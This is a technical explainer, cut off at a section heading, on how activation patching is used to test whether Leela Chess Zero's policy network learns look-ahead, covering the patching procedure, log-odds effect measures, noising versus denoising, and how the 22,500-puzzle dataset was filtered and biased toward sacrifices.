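# Activation patching for detecting planning and look-ahead in game-playing neural networks

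## The question and the chess network on which it is mainly tested

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network's internal state influence its output. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces a single internal value with the matching value from a run on a slightly different input, and measures how much the output changes. Since 2024, researchers have applied the method to a chess-playing network to learn whether it finds good moves by computing the moves that could follow.

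Conventional chess engines look ahead by playing out candidate moves, the replies to those moves and the replies to the replies, then picking the move with the best outcome. A policy network, with no such search program around it, takes a game position and returns a probability for each legal move in one forward pass, in which the numbers that encode the board go through a fixed stack of layers once. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a strong policy network has nevertheless learned to look ahead inside its layers, or whether it is a very large collection of rules of thumb about the present position.

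Either could be true. Human players look ahead, but they also recognise patterns. A knight move that attacks two pieces at once (a "fork") is often good, and a network could learn to favour forks from their geometry alone. Jenner and colleagues also point to earlier findings that residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running total, tend to sum the results of many shallow circuits, which is roughly what a collection of rules of thumb would look like. They chose chess partly because people know how to program look-ahead by hand, and so know what to look for inside a network.

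### Look-ahead, search, heuristics

A *move* here means one action by one player, which chess players call a "ply" or half-move. The player whose turn it is makes the 1st and 3rd moves from a position, and the opponent makes the 2nd. The *principal variation* is the best sequence of moves for both sides from that position.

A *heuristic* scores a move using features of the current position, without representing any later move. *Look-ahead* means choosing the current move using internal representations of later moves or their consequences, even if they cover only one line of play. *Search* is look-ahead that also compares several lines, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for it. *Planning* is a looser term for choosing an action based on later actions and their effects, whether or not alternatives are compared. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of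 chess neural networks*, frames the question as planning algorithms versus pattern matching and heuristics.

These definitions don't cleanly separate heuristics from look-ahead. For example, the rule "a rook that can reach an open column beside the enemy king is dangerous" uses only features of the present board, yet it is about something the rook might do later. In *Evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural network*, a critic of the 2024 paper calls the term "look-ahead" fuzzy and interprets the same experiments differently. The critic cares whether the network looks ahead because the answer might bear on whether large language models can reach human capabilities without further algorithmic breakthroughs. Jenner and colleagues are more careful, saying that results on a chess network allow no immediate conclusions about language models.

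### A knight sacrifice on g6

One puzzle from Jenner and colleagues serves as the running example. Chess players label the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8, so g6 is the square where column g meets row 6. White is to move. White has a knight on f4, a rook on d4 and a queen on b3. Black's king stands in the corner on h8, with a pawn directly in front of it on h7. The principal variation has three moves:

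1. **White's knight goes from f4 to g6.** From there it attacks the king, so Black must respond at once. The king cannot step sideways to g8, because the white queen covers that square along the diagonal from b3. Black's one legal reply is to take the knight.
2. **Black's pawn takes the knight on g6.** Pawns capture diagonally, so the pawn leaves column h. Nothing now shields the king from an attack up that column.
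3. **White's rook goes from d4 to h4.** The knight used to block the rook's path along row 4, and it has gone. On h4 the rook attacks the king up the open column, and Black has no escape. This is checkmate, and White wins.

The first move is a *sacrifice*, meaning that White gives up a knight on purpose. The move is good because of what happens on h4, a square the knight neither leaves nor lands on. Judged only by the piece count after the capture, it would look like a blunder, since White has lost a knight and gained nothing.

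Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, report that the network finds the knight sacrifice, giving it a probability of 70.7%, while the next most likely move, a quiet push of the a-pawn, gets 5.8%. They decoded provisional move probabilities from each layer as well. In the middle layers, the most likely move was usually a rook attack on Black's queen, whose probability peaked at 69.4%. The sacrifice ranked first only from the tenth of the fifteen layers onward, starting at 14.7%. Its late rise is equally consistent with a calculation that takes many layers to complete and with a late heuristic that outweighs earlier, cruder ones.

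### Why strong play does not settle the matter

Leela's policy network plays chess well, but strong play alone does not show that it looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the online chess site Lichess that used only a Leela policy network and reached ratings above 2600 in two of the faster forms of the game. Chess ratings run from about 500 for weak players to about 3000 for the strongest humans. Sandmann and colleagues put the network from the patching studies on the same site, where its ratings were between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit. Their bot played only other bots, so its ratings are not easily compared with those of the first bot.

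Newer networks are even stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2374 for a 191-million-parameter successor that played the top move from a single forward pass. The network also solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a recent Leela network, BT4, as grandmaster-level on its policy alone, and reports that it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Five games against one opponent are weak evidence of grandmaster strength, but nobody disputes that these networks play far better than most amateurs.

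But both explanations predict this. A network with around a hundred million parameters can store a great many patterns, and good enough patterns would produce good moves. In the puzzle above, the network could have recognised a knight check beside a cornered king, with the queen on the long diagonal and the rook ready to swing across. It could have learned that such configurations favour the knight move without representing the rook move at all. Harder puzzles make the pattern explanation less likely but never rule it out.

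A single pass through the network does not rule out look-ahead, even though it never plays out moves on a board. Fifteen layers in sequence can carry out several dependent steps, and a line of three moves is short. Since the network could choose the same moves with or without look-ahead, the researchers intervene on the computation between input and output.

### Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The patching studies use one of its networks, T82-768x15x24h. Jenner and colleagues picked it because it was the strongest officially supported Leela network when their project began. BT4 and other networks are now stronger.

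In normal use the network is only half of the engine. The other half is Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a tree of possible continuations. Sandmann and colleagues set out how Leela's version works. For each legal move $a$ in a position, the search stores the network's probability $p(a)$, the number of visits so far $N(a)$, and the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, $Q(a)$. Each round starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the largest value of

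$$Q(a) + \frac{c\,\sqrt{T}}{1+N(a)}\;p(a)$$

until it arrives at a position that the network has not yet evaluated. Here $T$ is the number of visits to all the legal moves of the position taken together, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly as visits accumulate. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The network evaluates the new position once, and the search passes the result back up the path, reversing its sign at each move because what is good for one player is bad for the other. At the end the engine plays the most visited move.

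Researchers remove the search to study the network alone. For its comparison, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) limited Leela's search to one node, so the engine played the move its policy network ranked first. Any remaining look-ahead must happen inside the forward pass.

Search still shaped the network through its training. The Leela team trained T82 on the records of searches that an earlier model had guided. In this scheme the target for each position is the share of visits that each legal move received, and training pushes the network's probabilities $p(a)$ towards those shares by minimising the cross-entropy

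$$-\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}\,\log p(a).$$

So the network learned to reproduce in one step a result that the search took many steps to reach. For the newer network of Monroe and colleagues, the search used 600 nodes per move in the training games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) likewise says that BT4's training data come from play with search, but that the network itself only imitates the recorded statistics.

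Training a network to imitate a search favors the development of something search-like inside it, because the right answer often depends on what happens several moves later. However, the target contains only the search's conclusion about the first move, not the lines that led there. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the network for representing the third move, and a network that reached the same conclusions by heuristics would score just as well.

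#### Squares as tokens

T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Leela's network instead keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, and every layer reads and updates these vectors. Together they make up the *residual stream*. At the input, the vector for a square encodes which piece stands there, some general facts such as castling rights, and which other squares a piece of some type could reach from it in one move. The encoding always uses the perspective of the player to move, so the network does not need to learn chess separately for White and Black.

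The network has 15 layers. In each layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares, and a small feed-forward network then processes each square separately. Each head assigns a weight to every ordered pair of squares, which sets how much one square takes in from the other. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head, and about 1.5 million across all 360 heads. The attention is bidirectional, so any square can draw on any other, whereas in most language models a token cannot draw on later ones. Leela's heads also have an unusual component, *smolgen*, which adjusts the weights according to the whole board. The patching studies mostly work with the final weights and do not examine how they were produced.

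Jenner and colleagues give the network's size as 109 million parameters, and Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for a network with the same label. The studies also differ in the network's input, and this difference does affect the experiments. The original network receives the seven previous positions along with the current one, so anyone who alters the current position for patching would also have to invent a plausible history for it. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further until it behaved the same without the history, and found no loss of strength. Cruz uses this adapted version, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly use the original.

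#### How a move gets its score

After the last layer, the policy head turns the 64 vectors into move probabilities. It treats a move as a pair of squares: the source square, which the piece leaves, and the *target square*, on which it lands. One small network $f$ processes each square's final vector in the role of source, and another, $g$, processes it in the role of target. The raw score, or logit, of a move from square $s$ to square $t$ is the dot product

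$$\ell(s \to t) = f(h_s)\cdot g(h_t),$$

where $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the final vectors on the two squares. The head discards illegal moves and converts the remaining logits into probabilities that sum to one. Pawn promotions need some extra machinery, which makes no difference here.

The logit for the knight sacrifice therefore depends directly only on the final vectors on f4 and g6, and not on the vector on h4, where the game ends.

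### Where a later move might be represented

Jenner and colleagues test the guess that, if the network looks ahead, it represents a future move on the squares which that move involves. In principle, the network could instead represent the 3rd move, for example, on some other square, spread thinly over all 64, or in a form that nobody would recognise. Their guess is based on the policy head, which scores the immediate move using only its source and target squares. The network must therefore gather what it has computed about that move on those two squares by the last layer, and it would be natural for it to handle later moves in the same way, earlier in the pass. Sandmann and colleagues add that the design of a transformer encourages information about a token to stay at that token's position, which for Leela is a square on the board.

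The hypothesis as stated covers both source and target squares, but the evidence has pointed to the target square. Jenner and colleagues found that the network seems to store information mainly there, and say they do not know why. Cruz likewise found negligible effects on starting squares. The working hypothesis of the patching studies is therefore that the network represents a future move on its target square.

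In the running example, this predicts that the vector on h4 should carry information about the rook's mating move somewhere in the middle layers, and that attention should bring that information to g6 in time to raise the score of the knight sacrifice. Interfering with h4 at that stage should make the network much less likely to play the knight to g6, while interfering with most other squares should not. The opponent's reply is harder to isolate in this puzzle because the pawn captures the knight on g6, so intervening on that square disturbs whatever information the network holds there about either move.

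If the guess were wrong and h4 did not matter, the network might still be looking ahead, with its representation of the rook move stored somewhere else.

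## How a patching run works and how its effect is measured

Testing the prediction about h4 requires an intervention that disturbs one square and leaves the rest of the computation alone. Activation patching does this with a value from a second, almost identical position. The *clean position* is the original puzzle. The *corrupted position* is a copy with a small change that makes the original best move bad. In the running example, Jenner and colleagues changed the contents of h6. The procedure then runs as follows:

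1. Run the network on the corrupted position and store its activations at every layer.
2. Run the network on the clean position and note the probability of the correct move, here the knight to g6.
3. Run the network on the clean position again, pause after a chosen layer, and overwrite one activation, such as the vector on h4, with the stored value from the corrupted run.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the pass. They now work from 63 clean vectors and one corrupted vector.
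5. Compare the new probability of the correct move with the one from step 2.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other square and layer of interest.

With 64 squares and 15 layers, a full sweep takes 960 patched runs per position.

Some results follow from the network's design. At the input, the two runs differ only on the squares that the corruption changed, so patching any other square does nothing. After the last layer, a patch on h4 can no longer affect the knight move's logit. Replacing all 64 vectors after any one layer would make the rest of the pass repeat the corrupted run. A patch on one square in a middle layer therefore measures how much of the difference between the two positions passes through that square at that depth.

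### What can be patched

The largest unit patched in the chess experiments is one square's vector in one layer. Patching it replaces everything the network stores at that square in that layer, including facts about the current board. If the corruption changed several things about h4, the patch does not show which of them mattered.

The next unit is the output of one attention head. A large effect suggests that the head moves information between squares, but doesn't show which squares. The smallest unit is one attention entry, such as the weight a particular head gives to h4 when computing its output at g6. Jenner and colleagues set such entries to zero instead of copying in a corrupted value.

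Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large units, moving to smaller ones, and finishing with *path patching*. An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the patched value, whereas a path patch affects only one of them. Path patching can therefore show, where ordinary patching cannot, whether component A influences the output only through component B, or influences it directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Zeroing one attention entry has a similar use, because it cuts the link from h4 to g6 in one head and leaves h4 available to everything else.

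Researchers can also patch part of a vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes many kinds of patching as special cases of replacing a subspace, meaning only some directions in the vector. In principle, such a patch could change the information stored at h4 about the rook move without changing the information there about the pieces now on the board, but researchers would first have to find the right directions.

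The effect of patching several components at once can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched several neighbouring feed-forward layers of the language model GPT-2 XL at once. The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. They recommend trying single layers first.

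### Log odds and the patching effect

If the network gives the correct move a probability $p$, the odds of that move are $p/(1-p)$ and the log odds are

$$\operatorname{logodds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, higher probabilities have positive log odds, and lower ones negative. The *patching effect* is the fall in this quantity:

$$E = \operatorname{logodds}(p_{\text{clean}}) - \operatorname{logodds}(p_{\text{patched}}).$$

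A positive effect means that the patch made the correct move less likely, and a negative one that it made the move more likely.

An effect of $E$ divides the odds by $e^{E}$. At a starting probability of 50%, the odds are 1. An effect of 1.88 divides them by about 6.55, which leaves a probability of $1/(1+6.55)$, or about 13%. An effect of 1.5 divides them by about 4.48 and leaves about 18%. Jenner and colleagues give both conversions for their own results. For the knight sacrifice, an effect of 1.88 would reduce the network's 70.7% to about 27%.

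The reason for using log odds lies in how the network turns logits into probabilities. If $\ell_*$ is the logit of the correct move, then

$$\operatorname{logodds}(p) = \ell_* - \ln\sum_{a\neq *} e^{\ell_a},$$

where the sum runs over all other legal moves. A patch that lowers the correct move's logit by 1 and leaves the others alone has an effect of exactly 1, whatever the starting probability. In probability, the same patch would look large at 50% and tiny at 99%.

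| Probability before the patch | Probability after | Fall in log odds | Fall in log probability | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.88 | 1.33 | 37 points |
| 90% | 58% | 1.88 | 0.44 | 32 points |
| 99% | 94% | 1.88 | 0.05 | 5 points |

The fourth column matters because Cruz describes the log odds reduction as a decrease in the log probability of the correct move. These two measures are close when the move is unlikely but differ greatly when the network is nearly certain of it.

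Heimersheim and Nanda give another argument for measuring effects on the logit scale. Each component of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so it can easily shift a logit by a fixed amount, but not a probability. This argument applies less well to Leela than to a language model, because Leela's policy head does not simply add up the final vectors, and a fixed addition to one of them does not change the logit by a fixed amount. Log odds are still a sensible choice, but an effect twice as large need not mean that a component contributed twice as much.

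#### Effects and the largest possible effect

Zhang and Nanda divide the raw effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs to measure how much of the possible damage the patch did. A value of 1 means that one patch accounts for the whole difference. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score language models' answers, uses the same calculation.

Jenner and colleagues report the fall in log odds itself. Their selection rules require a probability of at least 50% in the clean position and under 10% in the corrupted one, so the gap in log odds is always at least $\ln 9$, about 2.2. It must often be larger, since the network is frequently more than 50% confident. The average fall of 1.88 is about 85% of the minimum gap, but the share in a typical position could be well below that.

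This also makes raw effects hard to compare between sets of positions. Sandmann and colleagues patched positions in which the network chooses the wrong move. Log odds still work there, because the correct move keeps some probability and a patch can lower it. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved positions, which they attributed to the correct move's lower starting probability, since it had less room to fall. Weaker look-ahead would also produce smaller effects, and the raw fall in log odds is consistent with both explanations.

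### Other ways to measure the change

**Raw probability** is the easiest measure to read, but it makes effects near 0 and 1 look small. Zhang and Nanda found this in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which the model must complete "John gave a book to" with the right name. Earlier work had found two attention heads that hurt performance on this task. In their test, the corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of only 3% on average, so patching could lower that average by at most three points, and one of the two heads did not stand out from the noise. Both heads stood out when the effect was measured by logit difference. The same problem occurs near 1 in chess, where a patch can raise the probability of a move already at 99% by at most one point.

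**The logit difference between two moves** is the measure most recommended in both guides. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two moves' probabilities. For the knight sacrifice at 70.7% and the a-pawn push at 5.8%, it is about 2.5. The log odds of the sacrifice, which compare it with all other moves combined, are only about 0.9. The logit difference cancels anything that raises or lowers both logits equally. It suits sentences with two candidate names, but a chess position often has dozens of legal moves and no obvious second move for the comparison. The best move in the corrupted position could serve as one.

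Log odds avoid an arbitrary choice of rival move, but they can fall either because the correct move's logit falls or because another move's logit rises. Cruz saw this ambiguity in the last layer, where patching squares outside the main line suddenly had more effect. The square responsible was usually the target of the move that the network preferred in the corrupted position, so the patch had probably raised that move's logit without changing the correct move's.

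**Divergence between whole move distributions** compares the probabilities of all legal moves at once. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})=\sum_a P_{\text{clean}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(a)}{P_{\text{patched}}(a)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. It catches changes that a measure tied to one move would miss. But it also counts reshuffling among moves that have nothing to do with the puzzle, and it does not distinguish a patch that helps the correct move from one that hurts it. Jenner and colleagues use a related divergence for a different job, to pick corruptions that a weak chess network barely notices.

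**Checking whether the top move changes** is simple but crude. In the table above, the move that starts at 90% falls to 58% but is still the network's first choice, so this measure would record no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such all-or-nothing measures for finding important components, because several components usually contribute and each may be too weak to cross the threshold alone.

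The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend computing several measures, which takes very little extra compute once the runs are done.

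None of these measures distinguishes a specific effect from general damage. A patch that only disrupted the network's computation in general would push its probabilities towards an even spread over all legal moves, which would also lower the log odds of the correct move. The effect of patching h4 is therefore informative only when compared with the effects of patching other squares in the same way.

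### The two directions

The procedure above copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. An experimenter can also run the network on the corrupted position, insert one activation from the clean run, and check whether this restores the original move. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction *noising* and the second *denoising*.

Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the information it carries is *necessary*, meaning that the network stops favouring the move when only this part is wrong. Copying from clean into corrupted tests whether the information is *sufficient* to restore the move when everything else is wrong. The two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a very small network.

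Suppose two components, A and B, feed an output C. Both have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and C = 1 means the network plays the correct move. In a joint (AND) network, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. In a redundant (OR) network, C is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Network | Copy corrupted A into the clean run | Copy clean A into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
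| Joint: A AND B | C falls from 1 to 0, so the test finds A | C stays at 0, so the test misses A |
| Redundant: A OR B | C stays at 1, so the test misses A | C rises from 0 to 1, so the test finds A |

The same holds for B. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, in which the contributions of A and B are summed. Patching in either direction then finds both components, because each component shifts the total.

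Suppose the network stored information about the mating rook move on h4 and a second copy on h8, where the black king stands, and either copy was enough. Corrupting h4 alone would have no effect, even though h4 held the information that the look-ahead hypothesis predicts. Now suppose the network needs one fact from h4 and another from g8 to choose the knight sacrifice, and the corruption spoiled both. Restoring h4 alone would not bring the sacrifice back, although corrupting h4 in the clean run would remove it.

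The second direction is harder to interpret in later layers. Before a late layer computes its vector for g6, earlier layers may already have moved the relevant information there from h4. Copying that late clean vector into the corrupted run could then restore much of the knight move's score even though h4 is still corrupted. This would show that g6 is enough at that depth, but not whether h4 was needed in earlier layers.

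Jenner and colleagues copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean run and report no test in the reverse direction. The two later studies, by Cruz and by Sandmann and colleagues, adopted this procedure. The main chess results therefore concern necessity, and large effects are more informative than small ones. A large effect shows that the network was using something on that square, while a small effect could mean that the square held nothing relevant or that another square held the same information. A reverse test would help with the second possibility. It would insert the clean h4 vector into the corrupted run and check whether the knight move's probability rises again from under 10%.

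Even a large effect shows necessity only in a narrow sense. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a patching result strictly establishes only that changing a component is sufficient to change the output on average. Heimersheim and Nanda use "sufficient" differently, to mean enough to restore the original behaviour. Whether the output on a specific input *would* have been different without the component depends on what is held fixed. In the chess experiments, the experimenter holds every other activation at the patched layer at its clean value. The paper still supports testing both directions, as a practical way to narrow the gap between what patching establishes and a claim of necessity.

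### Zeros, averages and noise

Two alternatives to patching are *zero-ablation*, which sets an activation to zero, and *mean-ablation*, which sets it to its average over a dataset. Both are convenient because they need only the clean position, but they remove too much. Setting the vector on h4 to zero would erase any trace of the rook's mating move, along with the fact that h4 is empty and anything else the later layers use from that square. If the network then played a different move, any of these losses could be the reason. Patching from a similar position keeps what the two positions have in common and replaces only what differs.

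Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that zero has no special meaning for such a vector, and later layers may never have received a zero vector in training. They consider using the average slightly more principled, but in most situations they recommend patching over both, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to its natural states. Patching still creates a somewhat unnatural state, since it combines a clean board with one corrupted vector.

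The objection to zero is weaker for a single attention entry, where zero clearly means that g6 receives nothing from h4 in that head. Jenner and colleagues use zero-ablation for this kind of intervention. Zeroing the entry removes everything that travels along the link, whereas patching h4 removes only what the corruption altered. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that the two kinds of test can give different results. The effect of patching a component depends on how much it differs between two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on what it contributes on one input, and in general neither effect limits the size of the other. Agreement between the two tests in Leela is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same test.

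The experimenter can also add *Gaussian noise* (random numbers) to the network's encoding of the input instead of changing the input itself, and then copy clean activations into the noisy run. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping a key word for a similar one, and found that noise could produce peaks two to five times as high when they looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They suspect that noise breaks the model's normal workings. In the task with two names, certain heads of GPT-2 small gave 58% of their attention to the correct name in clean sentences. After a swap, the heads behaved in the same way with the roles of the names reversed. After noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other.

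Another reason to avoid noise in chess is that each square holds a particular piece or none. A noisy encoding doesn't correspond to any position, and so there is no best move to compare with the network's choice. Adding or removing a pawn produces a board where the network's move can still be judged right or wrong.

### Origins of the method and later advice

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in language models in 2020. Geiger and colleagues developed the same kind of swap in 2020 and 2021 under the name "interchange intervention", to check whether parts of a network play the roles a proposed algorithm assigns them. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used the version with Gaussian noise to look for stored facts in language models.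 They called it "causal tracing", a name some researchers now use for patching in general.

Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues used patching and path patching to work out how GPT-2 small handles sentences with two names. The following year, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* applied both techniques to a game-playing network, basing its approach directly on that study.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly added to the two guides' advice rather than overturning it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, fresh inputs and control patches on unrelated states. It considers the evidence for a mechanism strong only if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

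By that standard, the evidence from Leela is uneven. Jenner and colleagues combined patching with ablation, compared the squares of interest with all the others, and averaged over 22,500 puzzles. They did not restore a move by patching in the reverse direction, and they say they cannot describe precisely how the network implements look-ahead. Building a simpler replacement would require such a description.

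## Choosing the positions to test

Even if Leela's network can look ahead, it may not do so in every position. When the opponent has left a queen undefended, a rule about undefended pieces is enough to find the capture. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network always looks ahead, and they point out that people also judge many positions without calculating. A random sample would include many positions that don't require look-ahead, and averaging over them could hide a real effect. If patching the 3rd move's target square had an effect of 1.88 in one position in twenty and no effect in the rest, the average would be only 0.09.

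Random positions also lack an obvious square to patch. In a quiet opening position, the player may have five good moves and the opponent several sensible replies to each. The experimenter then can't pick out one 3rd move whose target square ought to matter, or one correct move whose log odds patching could lower.

A useful clean position has one best line, and the network has to find it, since otherwise there is no correct choice for a patch to disturb. Simple heuristics should also fail on the position, because if a crude rule picks the right move, the network's success is no evidence that it does anything more than follow such a rule.

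### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, all with a principal variation of at least three moves. Lichess generates its puzzles automatically from games between people. In each puzzle, the player who moves first has an advantage, and only one move preserves it at each of their turns. This ensures a single best line on the player's side, but many of the puzzles are easy.

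To remove the easy ones, the researchers used a *weak model*, a small Leela network called Little Demon 2. It has 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than the full network, and it is a convolutional network, not a transformer. (The weak model also helps to choose the corrupted positions.) A puzzle stays in the dataset if it passes three tests:

1. The weak model gives each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
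2. The full network gives each of those moves at least 50%.
3. The weak model gives the opponent's reply, the 2nd move, at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles remain, or 2.5% of the original number. Most of the others dropped out because the weak model could solve them.

Both networks receive each position separately. To get a probability for the 3rd move, the experimenter plays the first two moves on the board and runs the network on the resulting position. In the running example, the second test therefore shows only that the full network would play the rook to h4 once Black has taken the knight. Patching is meant to test whether the network represents the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move.

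#### The limit of 10% for the weak model

This limit is meant to make every move by the player hard to find, including the later ones. A puzzle can still pass if the weak model gives the correct move somewhat more than an even share of the probability. In a position with 30 legal moves, an even share is about 3%, which is below the limit.

Lichess also publishes difficulty ratings based on how people fare with each puzzle, and Jenner and colleagues considered using those. They preferred the weak model because it measures difficulty for neural networks more directly and avoids human quirks. The same approach also works in domains without human ratings.

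The weak model's failure on a puzzle doesn't rule out that the full network solves it with learned patterns. It shows that the puzzle is too hard for the heuristics that fit into 390,000 parameters, but the full network has room for many more. The limit also applies to the mating rook move in the running example, so the weak model must have given an immediate checkmate a probability of no more than 10%. A network that gives a mate in one so little probability lacks many patterns that a larger network could have learned.

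#### The minimum of 50% for the full network

A move with a probability above one half is always the network's first choice, so this threshold guarantees that the network solves the puzzle. The threshold also applies to the 3rd move. If the network played the knight to g6 but failed to find the correct move after the capture, it would probably have chosen the knight move for a reason unrelated to the checkmate.

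The justification for keeping only solved puzzles changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, Jenner and colleagues argued that there was no reason to expect a network that fails a puzzle to represent the best line. In the published version, they argued more cautiously that the network may fail because it represents a wrong continuation. There are many possible wrong continuations, so the experimenter would not know which squares to examine. Sandmann and colleagues later studied positions that the network gets wrong.

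#### The minimum of 50% for the opponent's reply

The 3rd move usually depends on the 2nd. If the opponent had two equally good replies, even a network with perfect look-ahead could not represent one definite 3rd move, and nobody could train a probe to predict it. The third test therefore keeps only lines in which the reply is obvious enough that even the weak model predicts it. The running example passes because the opponent has only one legal reply.

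Researchers cannot use a dataset chosen for obvious replies to tell whether the network represents the opponent's move when the reply is hard to find. Jenner and colleagues found that the 2nd move's squares mattered much less than the 3rd move's target square, and one explanation they offer is that the opponent's moves in their dataset are typically obvious.

The researchers picked all these thresholds by looking through a few puzzles and judging which seemed interesting. They say they did not tune them on any interpretability results. The tests also use only the two networks' output probabilities, not their internal activations, so the filter did not select puzzles based on whether patching a square worked.

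### Two accounts of the same filter

Cruz reuses this dataset but describes the filter differently, and twice attributes the figures of 5% and 70% to Jenner and colleagues.

| Test | Jenner and colleagues | Cruz's account |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model on the player's moves | At most 10% for every one | Under 5% for the 1st move |
| Full network | At least 50% for each of the player's moves | At least 50% for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd moves |
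| Weak model on the opponent's reply | At least 50% | Over 70% |

The first and published versions of the 2024 paper both give the thresholds as 10% and 50%. The instructions in HumanCompatibleAI's *leela-interp*, the paper's code repository, name the script that builds the dataset but don't list the thresholds, so the discrepancy with Cruz's paper remains unresolved. Cruz's code is heavily based on that repository, so Cruz may have taken the figures from the code, which may differ from the 2024 paper's text.

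Cruz's version is stricter about the first two moves, but it allows puzzles whose 3rd move the weak model finds easily. If that version is correct, the point about the overlooked mate in one no longer follows, and the dataset could include puzzles in which only the first move is hard.

The disagreement matters little for the main patching results, because Cruz used the existing set of about 22,000 puzzles rather than rebuilding it. It matters more to anyone building a comparable set for another network. HumanCompatibleAI provides the filtered puzzles, the unfiltered puzzles and the weak model for download, so anyone can check this directly. If the weak model gives the first move a probability of 7% in even one filtered puzzle, that would be incompatible with Cruz's limit.

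### Too many sacrifices

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square, as they do on g6 in the running example. Before filtering, the figure was 47%. Jenner and colleagues explain that the player in these puzzles often sacrifices a piece, which the opponent then captures, and that such puzzles may be especially hard for the weak model. The percentages imply roughly the following numbers:

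| 1st and 2nd target squares | Before filtering | After filtering | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 423,000 | 18,700 | 4.4% |
| Different | 477,000 | 3,800 | 0.8% |

A puzzle with a shared target square was thus about five and a half times as likely to survive. A small network that mostly counts pieces would give a sacrifice a low probability, which helps the puzzle pass the first test. The third test probably pushes in the same direction, since capturing a piece that has just arrived is often the most obvious reply on the board. (Not every shared square means a sacrifice. In an even exchange, both sides also capture on the same square.)

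The imbalance matters because Jenner and colleagues found generally much stronger effects when the squares coincide. They suggest that sacrifices may be "inherently 'more interesting'" for the network, or that some of the components they identified specialise in sacrifices. Either way, an average over all 22,500 puzzles mainly reflects lines in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

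Suppose, for example, that patching a square had an effect of 2 when the first two target squares coincide and 1 when they differ. The average effect would be 1.83 over the filtered puzzles but 1.47 with the unfiltered proportions, even though the network treated each kind of puzzle the same way in both cases.

#### What such a sample cannot support

These puzzles cannot show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, because they are 2.5% of a collection already chosen for its tactics, and most positions in a game are not puzzles. For the same reason, the results do not show that look-ahead accounts for the network's overall playing strength. Jenner and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that settling the question would first require understanding how the network combines look-ahead with simple heuristics.

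The sample also can't show how reliable any look-ahead is, because it includes only puzzles the network solved. If a mechanism represented the wrong 3rd move in half of all difficult positions, and made the network fail each time, the averages would not reveal it. A dataset of puzzles with one winning line also can't show what the network does when two lines are about equally good. Cruz built a separate set of 609 puzzles for that case.

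A biased sample of positions can still support the claim that the network looks ahead in at least some positions, because the sample can contain genuine examples. Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the first version of their paper. They changed this to "clear evidence" in the published abstract, but still limited the claim to certain positions. Whether the examples are genuine depends on the patching results and on how well heuristics are ruled out. Selecting hard puzzles helps only with ruling out heuristics.

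### Sorting puzzles by their target squares

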